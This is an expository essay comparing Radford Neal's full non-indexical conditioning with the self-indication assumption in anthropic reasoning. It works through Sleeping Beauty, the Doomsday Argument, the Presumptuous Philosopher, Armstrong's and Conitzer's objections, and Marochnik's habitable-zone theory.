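# Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning compared with the self-indication assumption

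## The self-indication assumption and Bostrom's objection to it

The self-indication assumption (SIA) and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) are two rules for working out what your own existence tells you about the world. Both belong to anthropic reasoning, the study of evidence you can have only because you exist to observe it. The rules matter when theories predict different numbers of observers. One cosmological theory may predict ten inhabited planets and another trillions. You could exist under either, and it isn't obvious whether your existence should favour one of them. SIA weights each theory in proportion to the number of observers it predicts who could be you. Radford Neal, a statistician, proposed FNC as a replacement in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). FNC uses only the fact that someone with your exact memories exists.

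The mathematics is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Take the odds of theory A against theory B before some evidence E arrives, and multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories give to E:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) is the source of most of the field's vocabulary, illustrates the rule with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million. A fair coin selects an urn, and you draw ball number 7 from it. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 if you had the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 if you had the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you have the small urn. Nobody disputes this reasoning about balls, but people disagree about how to reason when the thing drawn is the person doing the reasoning.

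### Sampling yourself

Indexical information is information about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the universe contains. Bostrom's example is a dungeon with a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them painted blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner can know all of this and still not know the colour of their own cell. Bostrom says each prisoner should be 90% confident that their cell is blue. If they all had any other confidence level, a bookmaker could offer them bets on which the group was certain to lose money.

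The self-sampling assumption (SSA) generalises that answer. In Bostrom's wording, you should reason "as if one were a random sample" from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from. SSA only fixes certain probabilities, such as the probability of being in a blue cell given what the dungeon is like, and doesn't involve a physical lottery.

Who belongs to the reference class hardly matters in the dungeon. If ten of the blue cells hold polar bears, your confidence that your cell is blue becomes 80/90 whether or not bears count as members, because you know you aren't a bear. The choice of class matters when rival theories predict different numbers of members. Bostrom excludes rocks and bacteria but finds no sharp line that decides whether gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals or far-future posthumans belong.

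SIA adds that, given that you exist, you should, other things being equal, "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist" over hypotheses according to which few do. Bostrom and Ćirković make this precise in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts. Strictly, SIA is only that multiplication, but almost everyone who accepts it also accepts SSA, so "SIA" below means the two together unless stated otherwise. "SSA without SIA" means random sampling with no preference for hypotheses with more observers.

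### The case for SIA

The standard test case comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). On Sunday researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands Tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Beauty knows the plan but cannot tell which day it is when she wakes. The problem is to determine what probability she should then give to Heads.

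David Lewis answered 1/2. Beauty gave Heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and already knew that she would wake up, so she has apparently learned nothing. SSA without SIA also gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only Beauty's own awakenings. SIA gives 1/3, because Tails produces two awakenings and Heads produces one.

Neal uses a bet to support the view that Beauty should give Heads a probability of 1/3. At each awakening, someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if the coin landed Tails and loses her $3 if it landed Heads. If she thinks Heads has probability 1/2, the bet is worth minus 50 cents to her and she declines. If she thinks it has probability 1/3, the bet is worth 2 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3, about 33 cents, and she accepts. Over many repetitions, accepting makes money because she bets twice in a Tails run and wins $4, but bets once in a Heads run and loses $3. She can see this on Sunday,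 so she will want her later self to take the bet.

But the wager may be attractive only because Tails doubles the number of bets, even if Tails is no more probable. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), a mathematical treatment of such problems, concludes that neither betting nor long-run frequency gives a clear answer here.

A different argument, which goes back to Elga, is harder to answer. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that today is Monday. That news was certain given Heads and had probability 1/2 given Tails, so it doubles the odds of Heads. If she started at 1/2, she must now put Heads at 2/3. But she is in the same position as anyone who has slept well and is asked about a fair coin, except that this coin decides whether she will later lose a memory. If she started at 1/3, she moves to 1/2, which looks right. Bostrom resists this argument in *Sleeping beauty and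 self-location*, which rejects both standard answers in favour of a hybrid. As Neal describes that position, Beauty puts Heads at 1/2 both before and after the news, because her reference class changes when she hears it. Neal thinks such narrow and shifting classes are untenable.

Neal also offers a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem without amnesia. A sailor has a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. On Heads he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. On Tails he has a child with each woman. You are his child and have not seen the guidebook either. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child with him on Heads and was certain to have one on Tails, so by ordinary conditional probability the chance that you are an only child is 1/3. If you then find your city listed first, the probability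 rises to 1/2, as the probability of Heads does when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

The other main support for SIA is its effect on the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose you find two futures equally likely on ordinary evidence, such as the risks from asteroids and wars. In one, humanity dies out after a total of 10<sup>11</sup> people. In the other, it settles the galaxy and the total reaches 10<sup>14</sup>. You are roughly the 60-billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1/10<sup>11</sup> in the smaller future and 1/10<sup>14</sup> in the larger. The odds of the larger future against the smaller therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:1000. The calculation is the same as in the urn example, with birth rank in place of the number on the ball.

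SIA undoes the shift. The larger future contains a thousand times as many people, so SIA first raises its odds from 1 to 1000, and conditioning on birth rank then divides them by 1000, returning them to 1. The physicist Ken Olum (2000) shows in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that this works for any prior, because SIA multiplies the prior by the total number of people and conditioning on birth rank divides it by the same total. Bostrom and Ćirković credit the idea to Dennis Dieks and the first proof of exact cancellation to Kopf and colleagues in 1994.

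Bostrom points out that, as a defence of SIA, this would beg the question if the Doomsday Argument were sound, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Neal imagines archaeologists discovering that an extra 10<sup>11</sup> people once lived in ancient China. Your birth rank rises to 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>, the smaller total must rise to about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, and the odds of colonising the galaxy improve from 1/1000 to 1/500. It is hard to believe that a discovery about ancient China should make galactic colonisation more likely. In a stranger example from Olum, humanity learns that a nearby star will probably explode, and commits itself to a vast programme of space colonisation if it does. An explosion would then make us extremely early humans, so by Doomsday reasoning the star will probably not explode. The same reasoning applies even if any explosion would already have happened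 and its light would not yet have reached us.

Olum also argues for SIA without relying on Doomsday. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people on Tails and N people on Heads. You know N, and you know that you exist. If N is 0, the coin certainly landed Tails. If N is 1 or more, SSA without SIA gives Heads a probability of 1/2, so adding a single person raises the probability from 0 to 1/2. With SIA, the probability is N/(N + 10<sup>10</sup>), which falls smoothly to zero as N does. Olum's main claim, which underlies this argument, is that you should treat possible observers in the same way as actual ones. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that you are probably in the bigger one, and Olum sees no reason to think differently when only one of the groups is real.

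### How the reference class cancels

SIA has a further advantage, which Neal sets out in a short calculation. Let C be a reference class and D the set of observers who have observed exactly the data you have. Write |C|<sub>A</sub> for the number of observers in C if theory A is true, and similarly for D and for theory B. Under SSA without SIA, the probability of your data on each theory is the fraction of the class that shares it:

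$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{|D|_A/|C|_A}{|D|_B/|C|_B}$$

Change the class and you generally change the answer. SIA multiplies the prior odds by |C|<sub>A</sub>/|C|<sub>B</sub>, and the size of the class drops out:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{|D|_A}{|D|_B}$$

Each theory ends up with a weight proportional to the number of observers who share your data, as long as the reference class includes everyone who could have observed what you have observed.

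An example from Olum shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans on Heads, or the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees on Tails. You are one of the humans. Under SSA without SIA, if chimpanzees belong to the reference class, you had only a 1% chance of being human on Tails, so Heads is 99% likely. If they don't belong, Heads stays at 1/2. The probability of Heads therefore depends on a theory of chimpanzee intellect, even though you already know you are not a chimpanzee. Under SIA, ten observers fit your data on either outcome, so Heads has probability 1/2 whether or not chimpanzees belong to the reference class.

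Even the 1/2 answer to Sleeping Beauty depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes a great many awakenings by other people, a random awakening is almost exactly twice as likely to be one of Beauty's on Tails as on Heads, so SSA without SIA also gives about 1/3. Neal concludes that only a narrow reference class can give a different answer.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom nevertheless rejects SIA, chiefly because of one thought experiment. Two cosmological theories are equally plausible on all the ordinary evidence. Theory A predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and theory B predicts about ten. Physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since A is already a trillion times more likely than B. (The species counts are Neal's. Bostrom's own theories predict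 a trillion trillion observers and a trillion trillion trillion, which gives the same ratio.)

Even an experimental result favouring B would leave the philosopher confident in A. Suppose that, if A were true, the experiment would wrongly favour B only once in a million trials. The philosopher's odds in favour of A would then drop from a trillion to one to about a million to one. Neal notes that fraud, incompetence or bad luck surely affect more than one experiment in a trillion, so almost no laboratory result could change this philosopher's mind.

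The Doomsday shift cancels SIA only for someone who knows their birth rank in the population at issue, and nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the cosmos. In Bostrom's view, this leaves SIA with an uncancelled bias towards populous worlds. The same bias appears on a small scale. Say a machine creates one person with probability 999/1000 and a million people with probability 1/1000, and you wake in a dark room knowing only this. SIA makes it about a thousand to one that the machine created the million, although nothing you can see would be surprising if you were alone. And if one theory makes the universe finite and another makes it infinite, SIA gives the infinite one probability 1 before anyone has made any astronomical observations.

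Bostrom also argues that SIA would be right if someone had picked you from a list of all possible people and then checked whether you existed, because the check could have failed. But you could never have learned that you don't exist. On his view, you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, and your existence counts only against theories on which there would probably have been no observers in your class. Bostrom and Olum disagree on this point, and the thought experiment does not settle it. Bostrom and Ćirković regard the philosopher's conclusion as close to a reductio of SIA. Olum accepts the conclusion, given equal priors, and Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, treats it as an unwelcome conclusion that we should consider accepting.

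### What Bostrom keeps

Bostrom rejects SIA but still needs SSA. In a large enough universe, every possible misleading observation is made by some freak observer, and Bostrom uses SSA to explain why our own observations still count as evidence. But SSA with all humans in the reference class leads to the Doomsday Argument, and without SIA nothing cancels it. Leslie accepts the argument's conclusion. Anyone who rejects both that conclusion and SIA has to change SSA.

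Bostrom modifies SSA to sample observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets different moments use different reference classes. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates a black-bearded man, and on Heads also creates a white-bearded man in a second room. The lights are off at first. When they come on, you see that your beard is black. SSA without SIA raises your probability of Tails from 1/2 to 2/3, because everyone has a black beard on Tails but only half do on Heads. This is a small version of the shift in the Doomsday argument. But if the moments that know their beard is black form their own reference class, every member sees a black beard however the coin fell, so the observation favours neither outcome and your probability stays at 1/2. Someone who treats their own place in human history in a similar way can avoid the Doomsday argument's conclusion.

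This makes the Doomsday Argument inconclusive, which is all Bostrom claims. It does not show that the narrower class is correct, and someone who prefers the class of all humans still gets the shift. Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, on which reasonable people may differ. Neal finds this unconvincing because a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas deciding to count apes or posthumans as one's peers is at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect whether one expects humanity to reach the stars.

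In Neal's view, SSA and SIA together gave the right answers on Sleeping Beauty, Doomsday and freak observers, but seemed to fail on the Presumptuous Philosopher. Dropping SIA made that problem look manageable, but gave the wrong answers on Sleeping Beauty and Doomsday. In 2006, Neal proposed abandoning both assumptions as ad hoc and conditioning instead on everything you remember, leaving out the indexical fact that the memories are yours. Since the reference class cancels out when SSA and SIA are combined, there may be a way to reach the same answer without choosing one.

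## Full non-indexical conditioning and where it departs from the self-indication assumption

To predict tomorrow's weather, you would use today's barometric pressure and ignore the name of your kindergarten teacher. You could include the name, since conditioning on an irrelevant fact doesn't change the answer. Neal thinks it is hard to tell which facts are irrelevant in anthropic problems, so he considers it safer to condition on everything you remember.

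FNC conditions on all your memories but leaves out the indexical fact that they are yours. For each theory about the universe, you need the probability that at least one person with all your memories exists if the theory is true. Bayes' rule then uses these probabilities to update your priors. You don't have to choose a reference class, because you don't ask what broader group of observers you might have come from.

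Nobody can calculate the probability that a universe contains someone with your memories, but comparing two theories requires only the ratio of this probability under one theory to its value under the other. Neal makes this easier by dividing your memories into two parts. The first is your scientific knowledge, which many other people may share, and conditioning on it produces what a scientist would ordinarily call a prior. Conditioning on the rest of your memories, which make you unique, supplies the anthropic part. The probabilities can reflect physical chance, ignorance, or an inability to work out what a theory implies.

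### Neal's coin-flip experiment

Suppose philosophers recruit you for an experiment without telling you how many subjects there are. You consider every number N from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each subject sits alone in a room, flips a fair coin three times and writes down the results. You write down HTT (heads, tails, tails). How likely is each value of N now?

One tempting calculation uses only the fact that some subject recorded HTT. Each subject has a 1/8 chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one of n subjects does is 1 − (7/8)<sup>n</sup>. This gives

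$$P(N=n\mid \text{someone recorded HTT})=\frac{1-(7/8)^n}{\sum_{m=1}^{20}\left(1-(7/8)^m\right)}$$

The result ranges from 0.0093 for one subject to 0.0690 for twenty. Neal objects that you had to record some sequence, so the particular one you got shouldn't tell you anything about N. He also argues that being recruited by the philosophers at all should favour large experiments more strongly than this result does.

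Both problems go away if you use the indexical fact that it was you who recorded HTT. If the philosophers drew their subjects from a pool of M people, you had an n/M chance of getting into an experiment with n places. Your chance of then recording HTT was 1/8, whatever n was. M and the 1/8 cancel, so the probability of n subjects is n/210, where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. This probability rises from 0.0048 for n = 1 to 0.0952 for n = 20.

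Neal then gets the same answer without the indexical fact. You know that the person who recorded HTT has your age, hair colour, schooling, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given subject has all these characteristics. The probability that a given subject has them and records HTT is ε/8, and the probability that at least one of n subjects does is almost exactly nε/8. The ε/8 cancels, which leaves n/210 again.

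The first calculation failed because "someone recorded HTT" was already 93% likely with twenty subjects, so adding more subjects could hardly raise that probability. A description that fits almost nobody doesn't have this problem. In ordinary situations, your memories are specific enough to identify you without the word "I".

### Why the rules agree, and when they stop

Suppose a theory predicts N observers, each with an independent probability ε of having exactly your memories, and let K be the number who do. SIA multiplies the theory's prior probability by the expected value of K, and FNC multiplies it by the probability that K is at least 1:

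$$E[K]=N\varepsilon$$

$$P(K\ge 1)=1-(1-\varepsilon)^N=N\varepsilon-\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\varepsilon^2+\dots$$

While Nε is small, the later terms hardly matter and the two rules nearly agree. At Nε = 0.01, the weights differ by about half a percent. At Nε = 1, SIA gives the theory a weight of 1 and FNC gives it 0.63. At Nε = 10, the weights are 10 and 0.99995. The FNC weight is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the theory has reached saturation once its FNC weight is close to 1.

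Take ε = 10<sup>−15</sup>, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and compare theories that are equally plausible on ordinary evidence:

| Observers in the two theories | Expected matches (Nε) | SIA favours the larger by | FNC favours the larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> against 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.001 against 0.000001 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> against 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> against 0.001 | 10<sup>12</sup> | about 1,000 |
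| 10<sup>24</sup> against 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> against 1,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 |

In the second row, the smaller theory gave a one in a thousand chance that someone with your memories would exist. The larger theory can raise that chance to at most 1, so under FNC it can gain at most a factor of a thousand. In the third row, both theories are saturated, meaning that each makes it almost certain that someone with your memories exists, so FNC favors neither. A real person's ε is far below 10<sup>−15</sup>, so saturation requires a far larger universe than those in the table.

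The two weights are related exactly, whether or not the observers are independent:

$$E[K]=P(K\ge 1)\times E[K\mid K\ge 1]$$

The last factor is the expected number of people with your memories, given that there is at least one. SIA includes this factor and FNC leaves it out. In a universe that almost certainly holds no duplicates of you, the factor is about 1, so leaving it out makes almost no difference.

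Unlike SIA, FNC therefore gives answers that depend on how alike the observers are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, let p be the probability that any one awakening produces the exact experience Beauty is having now. On Heads she wakes once, so that experience occurs with probability p. On Tails she wakes twice, so it occurs at least once with probability p(2 − q), where q is the probability that one awakening exactly repeats the other. FNC then gives Heads a probability of 1/(3 − q), which is 1/3 if the awakenings never match, the same as under SIA, and rises to 1/2 if they always match.

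Neal insists that q is practically zero because small details will differ between the two days. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate and blood glucose will differ enough to affect her thoughts a little. David Lewis wrote that the memory erasure makes her total evidence exactly the same on both days. Neal thinks this assumption makes a mildly fantastic story arguably impossible.

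Matching awakenings also seem to cause trouble with bets. If q were 1, Beauty would put Heads at 1/2 and apparently refuse Neal's bet, even though accepting it makes money on average. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, which builds on Neal's analysis, answers that such betting arguments rest on the wrong effective payoffs. Two identical Beauties will choose alike, so accepting wins $4 in total on Tails and loses $3 on Heads, which makes the bet worth $4 × 1/2 − $3 × 1/2, or 50 cents. Counting every duplicate's winnings restores the factor that FNC leaves out. A bettor who cares about the total will therefore make the same bets under either rule, so these bets can't show which probability is right.

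### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Anthropics* that FNC is inconsistent over time. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain one copy of you or ten. The copies start out identical and never communicate, and each then sees its own string of random bits. Before the bits arrive, someone with your memories is certain to exist in either case, so FNC gives one copy and ten copies equal probability.

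Now suppose each copy has seen ten bits. The probability that someone has seen your string is 1/1024 if there is one copy. If there are ten, it is 1 − (1023/1024)<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.96/1024. FNC therefore gives the ten-copy world a probability of 9.96/10.96, about 0.91. Every string has the same effect, so you could have been certain before seeing any bits that the probability would rise to 0.91, yet FNC still assigned 0.5 at that point.

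If the copies forget everything except the last bit, the probability of the ten-copy world falls to about 2/3, because the chance that someone remembers the bit you remember is 1/2 with one copy and about 0.999 with ten.

| Random bits each copy remembers | Probability of ten copies under FNC | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
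| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

This happens because FNC conditions on events that overlap. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the possible observations exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1 on each theory, so if one observation would raise a theory's probability, some other observation must lower it. But with ten copies, "someone remembers a 0" and "someone remembers a 1" are almost certainly both true, and their probabilities add up to nearly 2. Whichever bit you remember, the evidence therefore favours ten copies over one.

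Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) describes a similar failure with only two awakenings. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty discards the possible worlds that her evidence rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, which is in effect FNC applied to very little evidence. In the example, researchers toss two fair coins and wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell which one she is seeing. She sees a coin that landed Heads and must judge how likely it is that the two coins landed the same way.

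The Halfer Rule gives 1/3 instead of the obvious answer, 1/2, because her evidence rules out only the world with two tails, leaving three equally likely worlds, and the coins match in one of them. By symmetry, the answer would also have been 1/3 if she had seen Tails. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, she goes back to 1/2. Conitzer regards this as an egregious breach of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which you should hold a probability today if you are certain you will hold it tomorrow. Beauty knows that she will move from 1/3 to 1/2, and she loses no memories in between.

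FNC gets Conitzer's case right when it conditions on all of Beauty's memories. If both coins landed Heads, there were two chances for someone to have her exact experiences and see Heads. If only one landed Heads, there was one chance. The worlds HH, HT and TH therefore have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the coins match with probability 2/4, or 1/2. FNC gives the wrong answer only if the two days are exactly alike apart from the coin.

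Neal's point about real awakenings answers Armstrong in the same way. Ten real people in ten rooms would never be exactly alike, so FNC would give the ten-copy world a probability of about 0.91 from the start. The probability would still drift slightly, because 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> is not exactly Nε, but with ten copies and ε = 10<sup>−15</sup> the drift is about five parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. For human beings in a universe of moderate size, the inconsistency is too small to matter.

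The reply doesn't cover identical copies, such as ten runs of one computer program on the same inputs. Neal would respond to these cases with his general distrust of extravagant thought experiments. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, for instance, asks us to imagine someone who runs a Chinese-speaking program in their head and still understands no Chinese. Neal answers that such a person would need at least a billion times the usual human speed and memory, so what we know of ordinary minds is no guide to theirs. That is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about exact copies, but Armstrong's argument doesn't rely on those intuitions, because the shift from 0.5 to 0.91 follows from the FNC formula itself.

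SIA also produces predictable shifts in credence. Elga recognised that the 1/3 answer conflicts with the Reflection Principle, since on Sunday Beauty knows what she will think on Monday. Conitzer considers that conflict debatable, because Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday and may sleep through Tuesday. For a second example, suppose a machine duplicates you at once if a coin lands Tails and after a minute if it lands Heads. SIA makes Tails twice as likely as Heads during that minute and equally likely afterwards. In both cases the number of observers or awakenings changes. In Armstrong's example it stays fixed and nobody has to forget anything, so FNC's shift there is harder to defend than SIA's shifts in these two cases.

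One could repair FNC by pretending that every observer also remembers an infinite private string of random bits. No two copies would then match, and the odds would stop drifting. But Armstrong notes that with infinitely many different random bits and finitely many copies, FNC is exactly SIA. The repair therefore removes saturation along with the inconsistency.

### Whether "someone sees this" is your evidence

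Another objection is that FNC misdescribes what you learn. Suppose you ask a couple with two children to bring a boy if they have one, and they do. The chance that both children are boys is 1/3. The boy then mentions that he was born on a Wednesday, and the chance stays at 1/3, since you would have reasoned the same way about any other day. But if you had asked for a boy born on a Wednesday and the couple had brought one, the chance would be 13/27, because a couple with two boys has two chances of having one born on a Wednesday. In both cases you know that the couple has a boy born on a Wednesday, but what you should conclude depends on how you learned it.

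Under FNC, Beauty reasons as if someone had searched the whole experiment for an awakening with her exact experiences and found one, although she has simply woken up. If she instead treats her experience as that of one randomly chosen awakening, it is equally probable on Heads and on Tails, and the probability of Heads stays at 1/2.

The objection is right that FNC involves a choice about how to model the evidence, which the principle of using all your evidence doesn't settle. But treating your experience as a random draw from the awakenings that occur is also an assumption. It is SSA without SIA, and it does badly in Neal's coin-flip experiment. A randomly chosen subject is equally likely to have recorded HTT whatever the number of subjects, N, so the distribution over N would stay uniform from 1 to 20. That ignores the fact that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you. The search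 model gives the ordinary answer, at least in this case.

Some defenders of FNC go further and say that "today is Monday" isn't a proper proposition, because its truth depends on when someone says it, and that probability theory therefore has no place for it. This claim is too strong, because Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, sets up problems like Sleeping Beauty on a probability space that obeys the standard axioms and compares the main competing solutions within it. Defenders of FNC need a better reason to leave out indexical facts.

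Neal argues that once you have conditioned on every memory, an indexical fact could only add something that distinguishes you even from a person with exactly the same memories, which he calls an "essence". Suppose Beauty's awakenings on different days have different essences and she somehow knows her own. A second awakening then doesn't make her present state more likely, because it would have the wrong essence. The probability of Heads stays at 1/2, and SSA without SIA amounts to conditioning on more than FNC does. Neal thinks we shouldn't introduce anything so mystical unless leaving it out leads to implausible results.

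The 1/2 answer also assumes that a second awakening would not have made Beauty's present essence more likely to exist. If essences come from a larger pool of possible ones, a world with more observers is more likely to include yours, just as a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you, and the result is SIA. Neal concludes that essences are then pointless, since FNC gives the same answers without them.

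That conclusion holds only below saturation. If a world with N observers draws on M possible essences, the chance that your essence exists is N/M, and the chance that it exists and its owner has your memories is Nε/M. This keeps growing with N, whereas the FNC weight levels off at 1. Someone who believes there is a further fact about which duplicate they are therefore has a reason to keep favouring larger populations even when FNC gives them no extra weight.

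## The Presumptuous Philosopher under each rule

Bostrom's philosopher would be just as presumptuous under FNC as under SIA. Even the larger of the two universes is very unlikely to contain an observer with exactly the philosopher's memories, so FNC also favours it by a trillion to one.

Neal accepts this but argues that the thought experiment mixes two different cases. A theory can predict more observers because it predicts a higher density of them in a universe of the same size, or because it predicts a bigger universe. Bostrom and Ćirković describe a version of each and treat them alike. Neal thinks that SIA and FNC are right in the density case, and that we know too little about the size case to say that they are wrong there.

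### Marochnik's theory

The test case for density is a 1983 proposal by the astrophysicist Leonid Marochnik that earth-like planets form only around stars that circle the galaxy at about the same rate as its spiral arms. Those stars occupy a narrow zone that makes up a fraction f of the galaxy, perhaps between 0.01 and 0.1. The rival theory is that such planets form everywhere. Suppose that f is 1/20, that the two theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, and that nobody has yet measured where the Sun lies. Suppose also that species around different stars can't detect or affect one another, so seeing no sign of other species isn't evidence for either theory.

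Marochnik's theory predicts a fraction f = 1/20 as many observers as its rival, so SIA lowers its odds from 1 to f. FNC does the same. If the rival theory predicts C earth-like planets, each with a tiny probability ε of producing someone with your memories, then such a person exists with probability εC on that theory and εfC on Marochnik's.

Astronomers then find that the Sun is in the favoured zone. Marochnik's theory made that certain and the rival gave it a probability of f, so the odds rise by a factor of 1/f and return to 1. Under FNC, your memories now include the measurement. Only a planet inside the zone is likely to produce someone who remembers it, and both theories predict the same number of planets there, so the odds are also 1. Under SSA without SIA, the odds start at 1, because both theories make it nearly certain that some observers exist, and the measurement raises them to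 1/f, or 20 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory.

John Leslie took this as an argument against SIA, since a theory that correctly predicts the Sun's position should get more credit than one that doesn't. Olum replies that the theory does gain credit, but from a low starting point. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of galaxy, one with planets everywhere and one with planets only in the zone. Someone living in the zone is equally likely to be in either kind, because both have the same number of planets there. Olum reasons about the two theories in the same way. But this treats possible observers like actual ones, which Leslie and Bostrom reject, so the comparison clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

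As with Olum's chimpanzees, neither rule raises a theory's probability because it adds observers who couldn't be you. The theory that bacteria are intelligent would add about 10<sup>21</sup> observers for every human on Earth, but SIA and FNC both leave its odds unchanged. SSA without SIA divides those odds by 10<sup>21</sup>, which Neal considers the presumptuous answer in this case.

You don't know which features of Earth depend on its place in the galaxy, so as far as you know, any of the planets might have produced you. The probabilities in FNC can reflect that ignorance. This answers the objection that a planet in a distant part of the galaxy could never have produced you because its night sky and chemistry would be different. Neal compares the problem to guessing from photographs whether a house is in India or Canada. Someone who doesn't know building styles has to treat both as possible,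 even though an expert could tell.

### Companion observers

To decide between the answers 1 and 1/f, Neal imagines a second observer who has the same information as you and so should reach the same conclusion. In the simplest version, a Prince shares Beauty's room in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The researchers wake him on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and erase his memory between the two days. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should give Heads a probability of 1/3, because she had a 1/2 chance of being awake with him if the coin landed Heads and was certain to be awake if it landed Tails. Beauty knows everything he knows, so if she insists on 1/2, she has to say that his reasoning, though correct for him, doesn't apply to her.

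Under SSA without SIA, Beauty and the Prince can agree if both use a reference class that contains all of their awakenings. On Heads, one of the three awakenings is Beauty's, and on Tails, two of the four are hers, so she gives Heads a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/4), or 2/5. The Prince also gets 2/5. But nobody had proposed that answer before, and it changes if more companions join them.

For Marochnik's theory, the companions are intelligent patterns of plasma that live in the atmosphere of every star. Both theories predict the same number of these beings. Those in the Sun discover humans on a nearby planet, which counts against Marochnik's theory by a factor of 20, since most stars under his theory have no such planet. They then learn that the Sun is in the favoured zone, where both theories predict planets, which returns them to even odds. Neal compares them to someone testing whether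 a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. That person has to look in a lake that isn't acidic, since finding the fish in an acidic one doesn't help.

The table gives the final odds in favour of Marochnik's theory when f is 1/20.

| Rule | A dozen star-beings per star | Trillions per star |
|---|---|---|
| SSA without SIA, each kind counting only itself | Humans 20, star-beings 1 | Humans 20, star-beings 1 |
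| SSA without SIA, one class for everyone | Both 20 | Both 1 |
| SIA or FNC | Both 1 | Both 1 |

The first row rules out narrow reference classes for anyone who thinks that companions should agree. The second row shows that SSA without SIA passes the test if the class includes everyone, as Neal acknowledges. But when star-beings are rare, they must then start out favouring Marochnik's theory simply because it makes star-beings a larger share of all observers, which is a form of the Doomsday Argument. What humans should conclude about planets also depends on how many creatures live in stars. Someone who already rejects Doomsday reasoning therefore has no reason to count this case against SIA.

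Bostrom could still deny that the companions have the same evidence, since a star-being might have found no humans, but you could not have found that you didn't exist. Neal's test relies on the assumption that this difference doesn't matter once two people have shared what they know. This assumption is plausible in the Sailor's Child problem, where the companion is your mother and it would be odd to disagree with her about whether you are probably an only child.

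### A million times more planets

A factor of 20 is easy to accept, so Neal also considers a harder case. You calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has about a thousand earth-like planets. You think there is only a 9% chance that Newton's theory isn't accurate enough for this purpose, but you repeat the calculation with Einstein's theory and get a billion. You make mistakes in about 10% of such calculations, so a very different result is ten times more likely if Newton's theory is inadequate. The two answers now have roughly even odds. FNC and SIA then multiply the odds of the larger number by a million, although you haven't yet checked your arithmetic.

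Reasoning from a companion's viewpoint also supports this conclusion. If the galaxy has 10<sup>11</sup> stars, a given star has an earth-like planet with probability 10<sup>−8</sup> on one calculation and 10<sup>−2</sup> on the other. A star-being who finds such a planet beside its own star therefore has strong, ordinary evidence for the second calculation. Neal still considers the resulting certainty excessive, and argues that it depends on the false assumption that species never affect one another.

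Let p be the probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. Whatever makes life like ours more common raises p, but it also produces more species that might have colonised Earth before humans evolved, or made themselves known to us. You remember nothing of the kind. Neal writes the expected number of interfering species as fpV. In this formula f is no longer Marochnik's fraction but a measure of how likely a species is to interfere. V measures the opportunity for other species to arise where their influence could have reached us by now. If interference events are independent, the chance that there are none is exp(−fpV), which gives

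$$P(\text{someone with your memories exists})=p\,e^{-fpV}$$

This rises with p until fpV = 1 and then falls. FNC therefore favours the density at which you would expect one interfering species, and gives less support to higher densities. At that density there is a 37% chance of no interference, so it isn't very surprising that we see no other species.

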